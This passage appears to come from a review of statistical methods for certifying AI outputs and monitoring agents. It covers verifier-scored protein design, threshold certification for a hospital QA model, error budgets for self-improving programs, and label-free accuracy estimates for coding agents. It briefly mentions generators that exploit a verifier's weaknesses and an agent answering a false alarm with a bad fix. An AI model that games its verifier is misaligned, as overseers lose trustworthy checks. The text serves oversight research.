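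In the simulation, the verifier's bonus for the correct target gradually moved to a neighbouring one, so high scores became misleading. With a 10% limit, the false discovery proportion averaged 8.2% for robust-core calibration and 8.5% for the simple repair. The more elaborate robust-core method therefore made little difference at strict limits, although its false discovery proportion came closer to the limit at lenient ones. The uncalibrated rule stayed far below the limit.

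#### Protein design

The more realistic test was a protein-design task, in which a generator builds a supporting structure around a fixed functional fragment. Each loop had 30 rounds of eight candidates. After the first round, four candidates started from scratch and four continued from a half-finished version of the best design so far. The verifier chose amino-acid sequences for each candidate, predicted how they would fold with a fast model, ESMFold, and scored the match. The oracle was AlphaFold 3, a structure-prediction model that takes more compute. Among other criteria, a correct design had to reproduce the fragment to within 0.75 ångströms.

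Hegazy and colleagues generated 300 labelled loops for each of two generators. They tested the rule on each loop in turn, using 199 of the others for the e-values and 100 for calibration. The share of wrong designs rose with the permitted level, from 5% to 20%, and hardly depended on whether the target was one, five or ten accepted designs. Raising either the permitted level or the target gave more designs. However, AlphaFold 3 is a predictor, so a "correct" design in this experiment has passed a check by a better model, not a laboratory test.

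The generator may adapt to the verifier in any way within a run, because the logged runs contain the same kind of adaptation. But the guarantee requires new runs to resemble the logged ones. A generator that retains information about the verifier's weaknesses from earlier runs would violate this condition, and so would an updated generator. The method does not cover searches that branch into several lines of proposals.

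### Certifying thresholds while the system runs

The methods so far set their thresholds before deployment. *Conformal Selective Acting* instead learns during deployment which thresholds are safe. In its example, a hospital's medical question-answering model releases some answers and withholds others, and at most a share $\alpha$ of the released answers may be wrong. The hospital keeps updating the model, so a fixed calibration set would soon be out of date.

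In every round, the model answers a question and gets a score that is low when the model is confident. In the experiments, the score came from agreement among several sampled answers. The system releases the answer if the score is at or below a threshold $q$. A deterministic check, such as a comparison with an answer key, then labels the answer.

The method keeps a separate e-process for each of 15 possible thresholds. Each one tests the null hypothesis that its threshold is unsafe, meaning that at least a share $\alpha$ of the answers it would release are wrong. With a stake $\lambda$, each correct answer that the threshold would release multiplies the evidence against the null by $1 + \lambda\alpha$, and each wrong one multiplies it by $1 - \lambda(1-\alpha)$. For $\alpha = 10\%$ and $\lambda = 0.5$, these factors are 1.05 and 0.55. If exactly 10% of these answers are wrong, the expected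 factor is $0.9 \times 1.05 + 0.1 \times 0.55 = 1$, so the evidence doesn't grow on average. If more are wrong, the expected factor is below 1 and the evidence shrinks on average.

A threshold is certified when its evidence reaches $2 \times 15/\delta$, or 600 for $\delta = 5\%$. Ville's inequality and the Bonferroni correction then limit the probability of ever certifying an unsafe threshold to at most $\delta/2$. The system uses the highest certified threshold and releases nothing until there is one.

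Certification can take a long time because the method sets cautious stakes, based on the safety margin observed so far. If 4% of the answers below a threshold are wrong and the limit is 10%, certification takes about 1,500 answers, whereas it would take about 265 with the largest permitted stake. In the experiments, starting the e-processes on calibration data before deployment shortened the wait.

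#### Assumptions and feedback

The guarantee does not require exchangeability, but it has three other conditions:

- The model and the score may change only between rounds, and each round's label can affect only later rounds.
- A higher threshold must not have a lower error rate. The method recalibrates the score with isotonic regression to achieve this.
- A threshold that has become safe must stay safe. If it may not, the system has to discard its certificates at regular intervals, and earning them again takes roughly 100 to 400 rounds.

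With probability at least $1 - 2\delta$, the error rate among the first $N$ released answers is then at most $\alpha$ plus a term that shrinks roughly like $1/\sqrt{N}$, for every $N$ at once. The extra term is largest at the start, so the theorem does not guarantee that the hospital stays within its limit from the first answer.

The method also needs labels for the answers it withholds. Without them, it has no evidence about thresholds above the current one and can never relax the threshold. The limit would still hold, but the system would keep withholding answers it could safely release. If labels are expensive, the operator can check a random sample of rounds. Checking one in five makes certification take up to five times as long.

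#### Results

The main experiment replayed 480 streams from eight benchmarks and counted a violation if the error rate among released answers exceeded the limit at any point after a warm-up period. The method had no violations. Conformal risk control had none either, but it released nothing in 26 of the 48 combinations of benchmark and limit. Three of the results for the new method are:

| Benchmark | Wrong answers before filtering | Limit | Answers released | Wrong among released |
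|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 31.5% | 20% | 39.4% | 11.4% |
| GSM8K | 5.0% | 5% | 71.7% | 2.6% |
| CaseHOLD (legal questions) | 34.0% | 25% | 49.8% | 20.3% |

On MedQA, the system withheld about 61% of the answers. By Kotte's formula, it would have needed to withhold only 14% with a perfect score. Much of the difference comes from the imperfect score, and some from the caution needed to stay below the limit at all times.

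The researchers also tested five combinations of benchmark and model in which the model kept training on its own correct answers. None of the 100 streams had a violation, and the system released at least half of the answers in each combination. However, the 20 streams for each combination were reshuffles of the same generated answers, so they are not 20 independent tests. Shuffling also removes the gradual change that continued training can cause.

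The hardest test used 16 settings in which the order of the questions was deliberately unfavourable. The system again had no violations, but it released nothing in 9 of the 16. The abstract's claim that the method never refuses to act is therefore wrong for these settings. A competing method that reweights past data released answers in all 16 but exceeded its limit in 12.

### One error budget for many rounds

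Some systems make a long series of decisions in which one mistake affects everything that follows. For example, a self-improving program may propose several edited versions of itself in each round and keep at most one. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Pay Once, Certify Every Round*, divide one error budget among all the rounds. If the first round gets half of a 5% budget, the second a quarter and so on, the probability of at least one wrong verdict across all the rounds is at most 5%.

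Half of each round's budget covers accepting a version that does not meet the required improvement, and the other half covers rejecting every version when one does meet it. The method can limit both errors because it can run the candidates on more tasks until the answer is clear, or report that the round is undecided. It reads the scores in a random order and stops as soon as it can reach a verdict. In six recorded loops in which a language model rewrote its own instructions, the method needed 19.4% of the possible scores on average and made no wrong decisions. A monitor of a single agent run cannot collect more evidence this way once the run has ended.

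### Estimating the share of correct decisions without labels

For some decisions, nobody ever learns the label. If a coding agent changes a website to increase how long people stay, the operator can run an experiment, but the result is noisy. *Agent Evaluation Without Ground Truth* (Cho, Lindon and Kallus, 2026) estimates what share of an agent's decisions were correct from such noisy results alone.

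Each decision gets two e-values, one against the hypothesis that the decision was correct and one against the hypothesis that it was wrong. The simplest upper estimate uses only the first kind. For a fixed number of decisions $M$ with e-values $e_1, \ldots, e_M$, it is

$$\hat\theta = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M} \max\bigl(0,\; 1 - w(e_i - 1)\bigr),$$

where $w$ is a weight chosen in advance. If a decision was correct, $e_i$ averages at most 1, so its term averages at least 1. If it was wrong, its term is at least 0. The estimate is therefore at least as high as the true share on average. With $w = 1$, a decision with no evidence either way ($e_i = 1$) counts as one correct decision, and a decision with $e_i \ge 2$ counts as none. Suppose that four out of ten changes have e-values above 2, two have e-values of 1 and four have e-values of 0.5. The upper estimate is $(0 + 2 + 6)/10 = 80\%$. The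 second kind of e-value gives a lower estimate in a similar way.

These estimates can be wrong for any single series of decisions. To get a guarantee at a stated confidence level, Cho and colleagues consider every way of labelling the decisions as correct or wrong, and rule out the labellings against which the combined evidence reaches $1/\alpha$. The remaining labellings give the range of possible shares. The bets must be the same for every labelling, because an agent can react to misleading evidence. In one of their examples, a good change triggers a false alarm, and the agent responds with a bad fix. The range then misses the true number of correct decisions 14.5% of the time with separate bets for each labelling, above the 10% limit, and 4.5% of the time with shared bets.

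They tried the method on two agents, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Haiku 4.5, which each proposed up to 50 changes to speed up the Python library NetworkX. They measured the running time after each change on 10 to 150 new random graphs, stopping once the evidence for or against an improvement was strong enough. When a change counted as correct only if it cut the running time by at least 5%, the lower estimate of the share of correct changes was about 15% for Opus, and the upper estimate for Haiku was 11%. This suggests that Opus made useful changes more often, but each agent had only one series of changes, and the estimates are guaranteed only on average.

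A monitor based on verifier scores still needs labels with this method, because the scores lack a statistical model like the one that makes the e-values valid for repeated timings.
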